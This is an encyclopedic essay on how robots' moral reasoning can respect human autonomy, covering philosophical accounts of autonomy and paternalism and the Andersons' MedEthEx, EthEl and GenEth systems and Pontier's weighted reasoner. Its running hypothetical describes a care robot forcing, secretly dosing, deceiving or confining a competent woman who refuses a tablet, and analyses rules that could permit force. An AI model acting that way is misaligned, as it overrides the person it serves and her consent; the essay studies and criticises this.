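# Human autonomy in the moral reasoning of robots

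## What human autonomy is and why avoiding harm does not secure it

People have autonomy when they govern their own lives by their own values and decisions. Kant made autonomy central to moral philosophy, and doctors appeal to it when they ask a patient for consent. It has also become a problem in robotics, as robots that lift, carry, remind and keep watch move into homes and hospitals. Such a robot can keep a person physically safe and still wrong them by forcing, steering or confining them. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into computers and robots, have therefore looked for ways to represent what a person is entitled to decide.

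Suppose an older woman lives at home with a robot that brings her medicines. One morning it brings a tablet that her doctor has prescribed. She is of sound mind and knows what the tablet is, and she refuses it. The robot could still make her take it by holding her wrists and putting it in her mouth, crushing it into her soup, telling her it is a vitamin, or keeping the front door locked until she swallows it. Most people would think that any of these wrongs her, but it is hard to find a safety rule that any of them breaks.

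The best-known rule for robots is the First Law, which the novelist Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories in 1942. Its first half forbids a robot to injure a human being, and its second half forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm by doing nothing. Putting the right medicine in her soup at the correct dose injures nobody, and neither does locking the door or holding her wrist gently. So if the tablet makes little difference to her health, the law does not forbid these methods. If the tablet does make a difference, her position is worse, because the second half then forbids the robot to put the tablet down and leave her alone. Asimov's Second Law, that robots must obey human orders, does not protect her, because it ranks below the First. Her order to take the tablet away lapses as soon as obeying it would lead to harm.

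A designer who widens the definition of "harm" to cover deceit and confinement still needs an account of autonomy. There is a reasonable case for the wider definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) points out that whether someone ends up better off looks like a factual question only as long as "better off" means things like a longer life or less depression. Once a person's good includes having others respect her as an independent agent, the question is partly a moral one. But under the wider definition, a missed tablet and a deceived woman are both harms, and to choose between them the robot needs an account of why the deceit is a harm and how much it weighs, which would be an account of autonomy.

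### A person's autonomy and a robot's independent operation

The word "autonomy" causes confusion because engineers and philosophers use it differently. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) explain in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that in robotics, an autonomous machine can perceive its surroundings, learn from experience and act without an outside operator. Philosophers also require, roughly, a capacity to choose one's own goals and act freely. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a robot with every human mental capacity might not meet this standard, since engineers would have given it the values it acts on. "Independent operation" is a clearer name for what engineers mean. A robot has more of it the wider the range of conditions in which it can act without human input at the time.

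Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, a paper on robots that interact socially with people, argues that giving a robot more autonomy does not always leave people with less. In one example, Sally is an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself. She would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel, but without help she cannot even adopt that aim. Her robot makes the tea while she carries on reading. It makes many small decisions without consulting her, such as how to cross the room without spilling the tea or stepping on the cat's tail. If Sally had to steer the robot by remote control, she would have more control over it but less autonomy, because she would spend her time steering when she wanted to read.

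The example works because Sally does not care how the robot gets past the cat. Formosa does not extend it to every decision. A robot that decides which callers are important enough for you to hear about, or picks your child's school, takes away some of your autonomy, and on Formosa's view it does so even if you agreed to the arrangement and the robot chooses well. The effect on autonomy therefore depends on which decisions a person hands over, and how important a decision is depends partly on the person. In another of Formosa's examples, a robot lays out a businessman's shirt and tie and orders his taxi, which leaves him time to read the documents for a meeting. The businessman, Sam, gains because he considers the tie trivial, but a man who enjoyed choosing his ties would lose something. For the woman with the tablet, the robot's route with the water glass is presumably trivial and whether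 she swallows the tablet is presumably not, but a robot needs some way to tell which decisions matter to her.

### When a decision is a person's own

A person can voice a refusal that is not truly her own, and philosophers mostly agree on the extreme cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) names brainwashing and addiction as the favourite examples of threats to self-government, but adds that there is no consensus about what exactly makes them threats. The proposed explanations differ on whether the content of a choice matters.

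On a procedural account, a choice is autonomous if the person formed it in the right way, whatever they chose. Harry Frankfurt supplied the model for such accounts in 1971. People have first-order desires, such as to have a cigarette or avoid taking a tablet, and second-order desires, which are desires about those desires. An addict may want a drug but also want not to be moved by that craving, and when he takes the drug he acts against his second-order desire. For Frankfurt, an action is autonomous when the person wants to be moved by the desire that moves them. If a woman refuses a tablet because she would rather not have it, and is content for that preference to settle what she does, her refusal is autonomous.

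There must be some reason why the second-order desire counts as hers any more than the first does. If that reason is a third-order desire, the series never ends. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt replied that the series stops when a person commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to go on deliberating. That seems a fair description of how deliberation stops, but it doesn't solve the problem of the hypnotist, who could implant a complete set of desires, including second-order ones. The resulting person would be entirely wholehearted, yet hardly anyone would call her self-governing.

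Gary Watson, who pressed the objection about the endless series in 1975, moved the test from desires to values. An action is a person's own when it follows from her judgement of what is most worth doing. This would distinguish a woman who refuses the tablet because it makes her drowsy and she values a clear head in the mornings from one who refuses it in a burst of temper that her own judgement condemns. Watson's test is better because merely wanting something shows little, but a hypnotist can implant values as well as desires.

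John Christman's answer depends on how the person came to have the desire. In his 1991 version, a desire is authentic if she did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended. His later version asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire, judging it badly or recoiling from it, if she reflected on its history. Formosa summarizes the test as whether you would revise a value on learning what influenced it. Suppose the woman distrusts the tablet because of a leaflet, then learns that the leaflet came from a firm selling a rival remedy. If this doesn't bother her and she still refuses, the refusal is hers, but if she feels cheated, it probably was not. But it is not obvious what Christman's earlier version implies about a man who now loves playing the piano and still resents that his parents bullied him into it.

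Philosophers disagree about whether the Deferential Wife, a housewife described by Thomas Hill, is autonomous. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, moves to a new city for his job, and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. The case is difficult because she is perfectly happy to live this way. She easily passes Frankfurt's test, and Watson's too, since she values serving her husband. She may even pass Christman's. Paul Benson objected, using the example of a student who has absorbed the fashion industry's idea of a woman's worth, that a person can absorb norms so deeply that she would not have resisted them even if she had watched them form. Some philosophers accept that the Deferential Wife can be autonomous. Marilyn Friedman allows that a woman who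 chooses subservience out of her deepest commitments is autonomous, though less so than one who rejects the norms that devalue her autonomy. Others take the case to show that any theory on which servility can count as autonomy is flawed.

The usual remedy is a substantive account, on which autonomy also requires certain values or norms. In Natalie Stoljar's view, the housewife is not autonomous because she acts on false norms about women. Susan Wolf instead requires an ability to tell right from wrong. Her example is JoJo, whose father, a sadistic tyrant, raises him to share his outlook. JoJo endorses all his desires, but Wolf denies that he is free, because his upbringing has destroyed his capacity to see what is wrong with them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies Wolf's view as strongly substantive, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on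 Autonomy* treats it separately, because a person with the capacity can still choose badly. Under Stoljar's account, a robot would have to inspect the reasons behind a refusal and check them against a list of valid norms. Under Wolf's, it would have to assess whether the woman can tell right from wrong, which she might be able to do even if she is quite wrong about the tablet.

Suppose she refuses the tablet because her husband regards medicine as a weakness and she has always gone by what he thinks. A robot built on Frankfurt's account would accept her refusal and take the tablet away, while one built on Stoljar's would class the refusal as not autonomous. It does not follow that the second robot may force her, since she still has not consented. But she has lost a protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy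 as a barrier to unchecked paternalism, and the lack of it, as in young children, as inviting paternalism.

Formosa notes a long-standing objection that substantive theories struggle to justify their choice of the right values, and the Stanford entry just quoted warns that "autonomous" may come to cover only ways of life that seem acceptable from one political or theoretical point of view. Uma Narayan's account of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public, lends the objection some support. These women acknowledge that seclusion limits their education and movement, but they also value the propriety and social standing that go with it, and Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes. In practice, a robot's "right" values would be those entered by its manufacturer or by the relative who set it up. If the robot misjudged someone like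 the Deferential Wife, it could act on that mistake in her home, which would affect her more directly than a philosopher's error in a journal article.

That is one reason for a designer to lean towards the procedural side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's distinction between basic and ideal autonomy gives another. Ideal autonomy is a goal that very few people, if any, reach. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of a responsible person who can speak for herself, and any plausible definition of it has to include most adults. A robot that honoured refusals only from ideally autonomous people would honour almost none. A middle position, which philosophers call weakly substantive, places no limit on what a person may choose but requires her to have some self-respect or self-trust, so that she regards her own decisions as worth making. The Deferential Wife may well fail that condition,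 and we can judge this without a list of approved norms.

### Competence, authenticity and something to choose from

Both camps typically use the same two conditions, authenticity and competence. Authenticity means that the values a person acts on are her own and not the product of manipulation or coercion. Frankfurt, Watson and Christman all tried to explain what makes values a person's own. Competence covers the skills and attitudes a person needs to govern herself. She can understand her situation, reflect on her values, imagine living differently, and trust her own judgement. Competence can vary across a person's life. Someone addicted to cigarettes may run every other part of her life very well, so a lack of control over one thing is poor evidence about the rest.

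Other people can also damage a person's competence while leaving her reasoning intact. Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a physician, treats her temperament as a medical condition. She trusts him and the science he cites, so she comes to think of herself as unstable. She can still reason perfectly well, but she loses confidence in her decisions and no longer feels that her conclusions are worth acting on. A robot might do something similar without force or lies, by answering each of a person's refusals with a question about how she slept and an offer to ring her son.

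Autonomy also requires an adequate range of options. Joseph Raz illustrated this in 1986 with a man stuck in a pit, who can only choose whether to eat, sleep or scratch his left ear, now or a little later. The man may be competent and his wish to scratch may be authentic, but he doesn't live an autonomous life because he has too little to choose from. Raz's second example is a woman on a desert island whom a wild animal hunts day and night. She also lacks adequate options, because all her choices, though important, are about staying alive. The robot that locks the front door makes its owner's situation somewhat more like the man's, because she can no longer choose to go out, even though she can still refuse the tablet.

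Formosa combines these elements (ends worth pursuing, competence and authenticity) to identify three ways social robots can raise a person's autonomy and five ways they can lower it. The table gives an example of each.

| What the robot affects | How it can help | How it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable ends | It makes the tea that Sally could not make, or frees Sam's morning | It takes over decisions that matter, such as a child's school |
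| Competence | It frees time for reflection, or encourages a person to trust their own abilities | A person's skill at deciding, or at dealing with other people, fades from disuse |
| Authenticity | It delays a drastic order that someone gives in a rage, or points out a bias in their reasoning | It exploits a person's weak moments to sell them things, or makes them act less freely because they feel watched |
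| Vulnerability | | A bad software update, or a company that puts profit first, can remove help on which a person has come to depend |
| Respect | | It manipulates or deceives people, and so uses them for somebody else's purposes |

Formosa's map rests mostly on imagined cases, and the experimental evidence it cites is suggestive at best. A 2019 review by Pu and colleagues of social robots among older adults found few high-quality studies and some signs of reduced agitation, anxiety and loneliness. A 2018 experiment by Nash and colleagues found that rejection by a robot lowered people's self-esteem. Self-esteem is part of competence on many accounts, but neither result measures how far people govern their own lives. One of the entries under "help" is also an interference. A robot that delays carrying out an angry person's order until he calms down is, in the meantime, refusing to do what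 he says. Whether this helps him depends on whether the anger or the later calm better represents what he values, which is the question Frankfurt and Watson argued about.

### A capacity and a claim on others

The woman who unknowingly ate her tablet in the soup can still reason as well as she could before. Her values are unchanged, and she is free to leave the house. Her autonomy is intact by most of the measures discussed so far, yet the robot has plainly wronged her.

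"Autonomy" refers to both a capacity and a claim. Joel Feinberg distinguished four meanings, which Hakli and Mäkelä and the Stanford entry both repeat: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, an ideal of character, and the sovereign authority to govern oneself. The last is a matter of rights, and concerns what other people, and presumably their machines, may do to her without asking. In the soup example, she keeps her capacity to govern herself, but her authority to do so is overridden.

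In medicine, the claim takes the form of consent. The 1979 Belmont Report, which set out American guidelines for research on human subjects, derives informed consent from a principle of respect for persons. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook on biomedical ethics made respect for autonomy one of its four principles, read that principle as both a negative obligation not to constrain a patient's autonomous decisions and a positive obligation to disclose information and help the patient decide. For the robot, that would mean not interfering with her decision and telling her truthfully what the tablet is for. They add that autonomous choice is "a right, not a duty", so she may also leave the decision to her doctor. Consent can also change what an act is. If she had asked the robot last month to crush her tablets into her soup because she hates swallowing them, doing so would be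 kind.

The claim draws on Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that the self-governing reason in each person was decisive ground for regarding everyone as equal in worth and deserving of equal respect. He also forbade treating people merely as means, even for benevolent reasons. On Kantian views, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism, denying an adult her own decision, however mistaken, treats her as a means to her own good. In the soup example, the robot uses the woman's body to pursue a health target without taking her view of that target into account.

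### Soft and hard paternalism

The same entry defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes it will benefit them. In the tablet case, the soup qualifies even though she never learns of it, because a person can fail to consent without objecting. Confining her because she is about to drive while drowsy is not purely paternalistic, since the robot is at least partly protecting other people on the road.

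The standard test case comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which a person starts to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought they could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". He immediately limits when others may intervene, though people often quote the passage as permission to do so. When harm is possible but not certain, he says, only the person himself can judge whether his reasons justify the risk, so others should warn him but not stop him. He makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect fully.

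Modern writers use the bridge example to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist would hold the walker back only to find out whether he knows the state of the bridge and is acting voluntarily. If he knows and means to die, the soft paternalist must let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to stop him even then.

The tablet case falls well on the side of Mill's line where the choice is left to the person, because missing a dose is ordinarily a risk and not a certainty, there is time to talk, and the woman is of sound mind. A soft paternalist could have the robot ask whether she knows what the tablet does, and tell her if she has mistaken it for one she took an hour ago, since the truth would correct that factual error. If she prefers clear mornings to a somewhat longer life, that is a value judgement and there is nothing to correct. Soft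 paternalism could not justify putting the tablet in her mouth, because doing so would not reveal whether she understands her choice. People who borrow Mill's bridge example also tend to overlook that a man held back for a minute can still cross afterwards, whereas the woman could not undo swallowing the tablet.

One serious argument for hard paternalism appeals to autonomy itself. Restricting a person now may preserve her power to govern her life later, which is roughly why Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery. If the tablet prevents a stroke that would take away her speech and judgement, forcing it on her might protect more self-government than it overrides. On this argument, autonomy is a quantity to maximise over a lifetime. A Kantian would answer that her authority is what matters, and that overruling her now is not a way of respecting her authority later.

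### What a robot would have to know about the woman

She has said one word. The account of autonomy that a robot's designer has adopted determines how much more the robot would need before it could treat that word as settling the matter.

- Under a bare rule against harm, it needs the effects of the tablet and the state of her body. Her opinion does not enter.
- Frankfurt's account requires it to know whether she is content to be moved by her wish to refuse. Her behaviour will not reveal this, since a willing and an unwilling addict reach for the same drug.
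- For Watson's, it needs to know what she thinks most worth doing, and whether the refusal follows from that or cuts across it.
- Christman's test calls for the history of her distrust of the tablet, and for what she would think of that distrust if she saw where it came from. No record contains the second item, because it concerns something that has not happened. The robot could tell her what it knows of the history and see what she does.
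- Stoljar's account needs the norms she is acting on, and also which norms are valid. Only the first is a fact about her.
- On Wolf's, it is enough to know whether she can recognise good reasons when she meets them, which she may be able to do and still be wrong this morning.
- A relational account, on which autonomy depends partly on a person's social relationships and standing, adds who has power over her and what it would cost her to displease them.
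- The competence condition requires an estimate of whether she can understand and weigh this particular decision today, and whether she trusts herself to make it.
- Raz's requirement concerns her circumstances: what she can still do after saying no, including whether the front door opens.
- If autonomy is a claim on others, and the designer allows soft paternalism at most, the list is short. The robot needs to know that she is a competent adult, that she understands what she is turning down and is choosing freely, and that she said no.

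## A medication robot that weighs refusal against harm

In 2010 Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a small humanoid robot to bring people their medicine and respond when they refused it. The Andersons believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. The principle includes duties to prevent harm and do good, and a separate duty, absent from Asimov's laws, to respect the patient's autonomy.

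The Andersons took the idea of separate duties from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven in 1930, including keeping promises, making amends and not causing harm. He called them prima facie duties, meaning each holds unless it conflicts with a weightier one. You should keep a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but not if that means walking past someone who needs an ambulance. Ross gave no rule for working out which duty is weightier and relied on the intuitions of thoughtful people. Buckley and Eckhardt (2010), in *The ethical robot*, report Susan Anderson's view that this gap is why few people adopted the theory. The Andersons tried to fill the gap by collecting cases where ethicists agree on the right action and having a machine-learning program find a rule that fits them.

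### MedEthEx and the fully autonomous refusal

Their first program of this kind was MedEthEx, an adviser for health workers that Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. It handles a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three of Beauchamp and Childress's principles apply to the choice: nonmaleficence (here, preventing harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy.

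Each action gets a whole number for each duty. An action that will probably prevent severe harm scores +2 for nonmaleficence, and one that will probably let it happen scores −2. Benefit is scored the same way. Trying again scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if not. Forcing the treatment on the patient has no score, because Anderson and colleagues ruled it out from the start.

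A decision counts as fully autonomous here if the patient understands the situation and the likely consequences of refusing, and is sufficiently free of constraints. The constraints can be external, such as pressure from relatives or lack of money, or internal, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, or values that will probably change. This account of autonomy is mostly procedural, but the phrase about changing values gives a worker some room to discount a value she dislikes by predicting that the patient will outgrow it.

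The program learned from four cases. The team based the right answers on a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on the judgement of its own ethicist. The scores below are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Accept | Try again | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | (−2, −2, +2) | (+2, +2, −1) | Accept |
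| Medicine for some symptoms of a passing virus, because of untrue rumours that it is unsafe | (0, −1, +1) | (0, +1, −1) | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | (−1, −1, +1) | (+1, +1, −1) | Try again |
| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast | (0, −2, +1) | (0, +2, −1) | Try again |

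From these, MedEthEx produced a rule that covers all 18 cases the dilemma allows. A health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm or lose a large benefit. The worker must therefore accept the decision of the man with the religious objection, even though he may die of a curable infection. In his case, accepting scores 3 points higher on autonomy than trying again (+2 minus −1), and under one clause of the rule, a 3-point lead on autonomy decides the case whatever the harm. When a refusal is less than fully autonomous, accepting it scores +1 instead of +2, so the lead is only 2 points and harm or benefit can outweigh it.

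MedEthEx has only two actions to choose from, so it deals rather awkwardly with the man who believed the rumours. A soft paternalist would tell him the rumours are false and then let him decide. MedEthEx would presumably have to class that as trying again, and so score it as bad for his autonomy, even though the truth would help him make a better decision of his own.

### What the Nao robot did

The Andersons then adapted the rule for an eldercare robot called EthEl, replacing "try again" with "notify". Instead of arguing with a patient who refused medicine, the robot would tell an overseer, typically a doctor. They programmed the rule into a Nao, a toddler-sized robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Their Scientific American article, *Robot Be Good*, describes a robot that could find the patient, walk over with the medicine, talk about it and email the overseer.

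The overseer enters five things: when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to develop, the most good the medicine could do, and how long before that good is lost. As time passes, the robot recalculates how far each available action satisfies or violates its three duties. It reminds the patient once reminding becomes preferable to not reminding. If the patient refuses, it can wait and remind again, and it emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. Reminding too often or reporting too soon would violate the patient's autonomy.

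Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine how a more capable EthEl might behave in an assisted-living home. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later. The robot accepts the delay because the medicine would only make him more comfortable at this point, and it continues its rounds. By the next reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in much pain without the medicine. The resident ignores the robot. It explains why it cannot accept another postponement, and when he still doesn't answer, it goes to tell a nurse.

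This treats the patient far better than hiding a crushed tablet in his soup, since the robot never touches, deceives or confines him. But the robot's rule is broader than the adviser's. According to Scientific American, a healthcare robot should challenge a patient's decision "whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm" or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. MedEthEx also required that the decision be less than fully autonomous. The article drops that condition. The omission is more serious because the article assumes that the patient is a competent adult, and competent adults are the people most likely to refuse for good reasons. None of the overseer's five entries concerns the patient's reasons.

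### How GenEth learns a principle

In MedEthEx the researchers had chosen the duties and their scales in advance. The Andersons' next program, GenEth, starts without any and builds them up in a dialogue with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe it in terms of five things:

- A **feature** is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. An integer records how far it is present (positive) or absent (negative).
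- A **duty** is an obligation to minimise or maximise a feature. Its integer records how far an action satisfies or violates it.
- An **action** is a tuple, or ordered list, of its duty scores.
- A **case** is the difference between two actions. To get it, GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one.
- A **principle** is a set of clauses joined by "or". Each clause sets a minimum for the difference on every duty. One action ranks above another if the differences between them reach all the minimums in at least one clause.

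Their worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the opening cases, each action is scored on three duties, in this order: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. In Case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane with an object ahead. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist says to leave the driver alone, and subtracting the other action's scores from those of the preferred action gives (0, 0, 2). In Case 2, the driver has been weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist says to take control, so the same subtraction gives (0, 2, −2).

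GenEth also makes a negative case from each of these by putting the two actions in the wrong order, which reverses the signs. A successful principle must cover (0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, −2) but neither (0, 0, −2) nor (0, −2, 2). GenEth finds one through inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Scores here run from −1 to 1, so differences run from −2 to 2, and the search starts with the clause (−2, −2, −2), which covers every case. GenEth then raises these minimums until no negative case is covered.

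With Case 1 alone, raising the minimum for autonomy by one point is enough. The resulting clause, (−2, −2, −1), excludes (0, 0, −2) and allows (0, 0, 2).

When the ethicist adds Case 2, GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2). An autonomy minimum of −1 is no longer enough, because (0, −2, 2) would pass, so GenEth also raises the lane-keeping minimum to −1. The resulting clause, (−2, −1, −1), excludes both negative cases but also Case 2, whose −2 on autonomy is too low. GenEth therefore adds a second clause at (−2, −2, −2) and raises its lane-keeping minimum to 1, since a minimum of 0 or below would admit (0, 0, −2). The finished principle is ((−2, −1, −1), (−2, 1, −2)). It ranks an action as preferable if it is at most one point worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy, or if it is at least one point better on lane-keeping.

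| Case | Clause (−2, −1, −1) | Clause (−2, 1, −2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: (0, 0, 2) | Passes | Fails on lane: 0 is below 1 | Preferable, as it should be |
| Case 1 reversed: (0, 0, −2) | Fails on autonomy: −2 is below −1 | Fails on lane: 0 is below 1 | Not preferable |
| Case 2: (0, 2, −2) | Fails on autonomy: −2 is below −1 | Passes | Preferable, as it should be |
| Case 2 reversed: (0, −2, 2) | Fails on lane: −2 is below −1 | Fails on lane: −2 is below 1 | Not preferable |

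The principle is learned so that it can also apply to situations nobody entered, but its answers there can be strange. A driver who deliberately pulls onto an empty verge to look at the view has the same scores as one who drifts there half asleep, so the car would take control from both drivers. Even the published principle, which has five clauses and covers all six driving cases, would do this. If an ethicist objected, GenEth would have two cases with identical scores and opposite answers. It treats this as a contradiction and prompts the user for a new feature or a finer scale to tell the cases apart. Anderson and Anderson accept that a principle built on so few cases is incomplete, and expect further cases to refine it.

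### The refused tablet

The Andersons had published a principle for medication a year earlier. *GENETH* (Anderson and Anderson, 2013) covers the choice of whether to notify an overseer and shows how the duties arose from contradictions between cases. The ethicist first considered a patient who would come to harm by refusing a medicine, and judged that notifying was right. In the second case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right answer was not to notify. In the third, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist again chose to notify. This case had the same scores as the second but the opposite answer, so the ethicist widened the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2.

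The last patient doesn't answer the reminder. Silence had the same scores as refusing a comfort medicine, but the ethicist thought an overseer should know about the silence, and so added a duty to maximise interaction. This was a good distinction, since a patient who doesn't answer may not have made a decision, or may be ill.

The woman with the tablet has answered, so the interaction duty is not involved in her case. For her, notifying ranks above leaving her alone if any of these holds:

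- It is at least 1 point better on preventing harm.
- It is at least 3 points better on benefit.
- It is no more than 1 point worse on harm, no more than 3 worse on benefit and no more than 1 worse on autonomy.

Notifying always scores −1 on autonomy and not notifying scores +1, so notifying is 2 points behind and can never qualify by the last route. The outcome therefore depends on what the tablet does.

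| What the tablet would do | Notify minus do not notify (harm, benefit, autonomy) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Make her slightly more comfortable | (0, 2, −2) | Leaves her alone |
| End debilitating symptoms | (0, 4, −2) | Notifies, because 4 is at least 3 on benefit |
| Prevent harm | (2, 0, −2) | Notifies, because 2 is at least 1 on harm |

Suppose the tablet protects her against a stroke, and she refuses it because she wants a clear head in the mornings. The robot notifies her doctor. It would do the same if she refused because she had confused the tablet with one she took an hour ago. The autonomy score describes only what the robot does to her, so it cannot distinguish an informed refusal from a confused one.

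MedEthEx could make that distinction if a health worker supplied the judgement. Accepting her informed refusal would have scored +2, and the worker would have had to respect it. The Andersons write in *GENETH* that the new principle gives responses equivalent to the old one, and add in a footnote that the new dilemma does not need such a wide range of values for autonomy. The two principles give the same answer when a refusal is less than fully autonomous. But when a fully informed patient refuses an important medicine, MedEthEx recommends accepting the refusal, while the robot would notify.

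The robot's answer has a decent defence. Telling a doctor is much milder than making someone swallow a tablet, and the doctor can ask her the questions that the robot cannot. MedEthEx's original rule could then govern what the doctor does. On this reading, the alert is soft paternalism, like stopping Mill's walker at the bridge. The defence works well for her first refusal but much less well for her thirtieth, because none of the robot's duties takes into account that the doctor has already asked and she has already explained. This matters outside the laboratory too. *Building a Companion* (2026) describes ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot for the home, which can keep track of a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

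The Andersons rule out forced treatment only by leaving it off the robot's list of actions. The medication principle doesn't forbid it, so the ban is less secure than it looks. Suppose somebody gave the robot stronger arms and added "hold her wrists and put the tablet in her mouth" to the list. If the tablet prevents harm, this would rank above leaving the woman alone, because the clause on harm sets no limit on how badly an action may treat her autonomy. MedEthEx's rule would correctly reject force. If force scored −2 on autonomy, accepting even a confused refusal would score 3 points higher, which is enough to decide the case. The Andersons could repair the newer principle by adding a case in which ethicists reject force, and they presumably would.

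### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons adapted Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence to evaluate GenEth's principles. In their Ethical Turing Test, an ethicist and the system face the same dilemma, and the system does well if its answers match the ethicist's. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas about medication reminders, a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 dilemmas, and most of them did on the other 11.

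These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance. About 60% of the questions were training cases, whose answers GenEth had built its principles to reproduce. One of the five ethicists had also worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the score is 95 out of 112, or 85%, and the four outsiders' individual scores range from 75% to 89%. This is still good evidence that most colleagues would accept the answers the project's ethicist had entered, but it is weaker evidence that the principles work on new cases, since only about eleven of the questions were new. No patients took part in the test, and the written questions supplied the facts, which a robot at a bedside would have to establish first as a large part of its job.

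Of the four topics, the ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. This topic is the most directly about autonomy, and it is the dilemma that MedEthEx addressed. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to put a machine in charge of something so sensitive, and they point to the clearer agreement about medication reminders. They may be right that ethicists accept an email to a doctor more readily than pressure on a patient. But the reminder robot's principle was developed from the contested dilemma, with the patient's reasons removed, and ethicists may agree more easily when a question omits those reasons.

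### Who supplies the number

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that the whole method depends on ethicists' intuitions. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details swayed people's moral judgements, and argue that professional ethicists are probably no more reliable than anyone else. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect, as they acknowledge, because it concerns whether ethicists act in line with their moral beliefs.

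Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, answer that robots should make ethical decisions only where ethicists agree. They expect this to leave robots plenty of room to act, since people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have no way to avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is true of the medication robot, which chooses not to notify if it stands still. The Andersons can keep robots out of a field where ethicists disagree, but a field such as medication contains both easy and hard refusals. A robot installed for the easy ones will eventually meet a patient who refuses on religious grounds.

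Hooker and Kim also doubt that a number can represent autonomy properly. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send a manager to prison, because this will please the media and raise its share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one point, they argue, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to prevent it, but only −2 if there were a single shareholder. This objection seems to me mistaken about the method, which does not add scores together. →

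## A moral reasoner with two kinds of autonomy

A group in Amsterdam built a moral reasoner that adds its scores together, and later gave it a fuller concept of autonomy than that of the Andersons, who represented autonomy as a single whole number. Pontier and Hoorn (2012) described the basic reasoner in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*. Pontier and Widdershoven (2013) presented a version in *Robots That Stimulate Autonomy* that separates freedom from interference from the ability to make a meaningful choice. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues (2014) combined it with a model of emotion and personality in *Moral Coppélia*.

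### Adding up the duties

The basic reasoner has three goals, each with a weight: 1 for respecting autonomy, 0.74 for preventing harm and 0.52 for doing good. For every action, somebody enters a number from −1 to 1 for how far it serves each goal. The reasoner multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and picks the action with the highest total:

Morality = (1 × autonomy) + (0.74 × preventing harm) + (0.52 × doing good)

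Pontier and Hoorn tested the moral reasoner on six cases from Buchanan and Brock, whose book had also supplied answers for MedEthEx. In one, a patient has an irrational fear of medicine and refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Trying again to persuade him scores −0.5 on autonomy and 1 on each of the other goals, so its weighted total is −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76. Accepting his refusal has the opposite scores and a total of −0.76. The health worker should therefore try again, as Buchanan and Brock also concluded.

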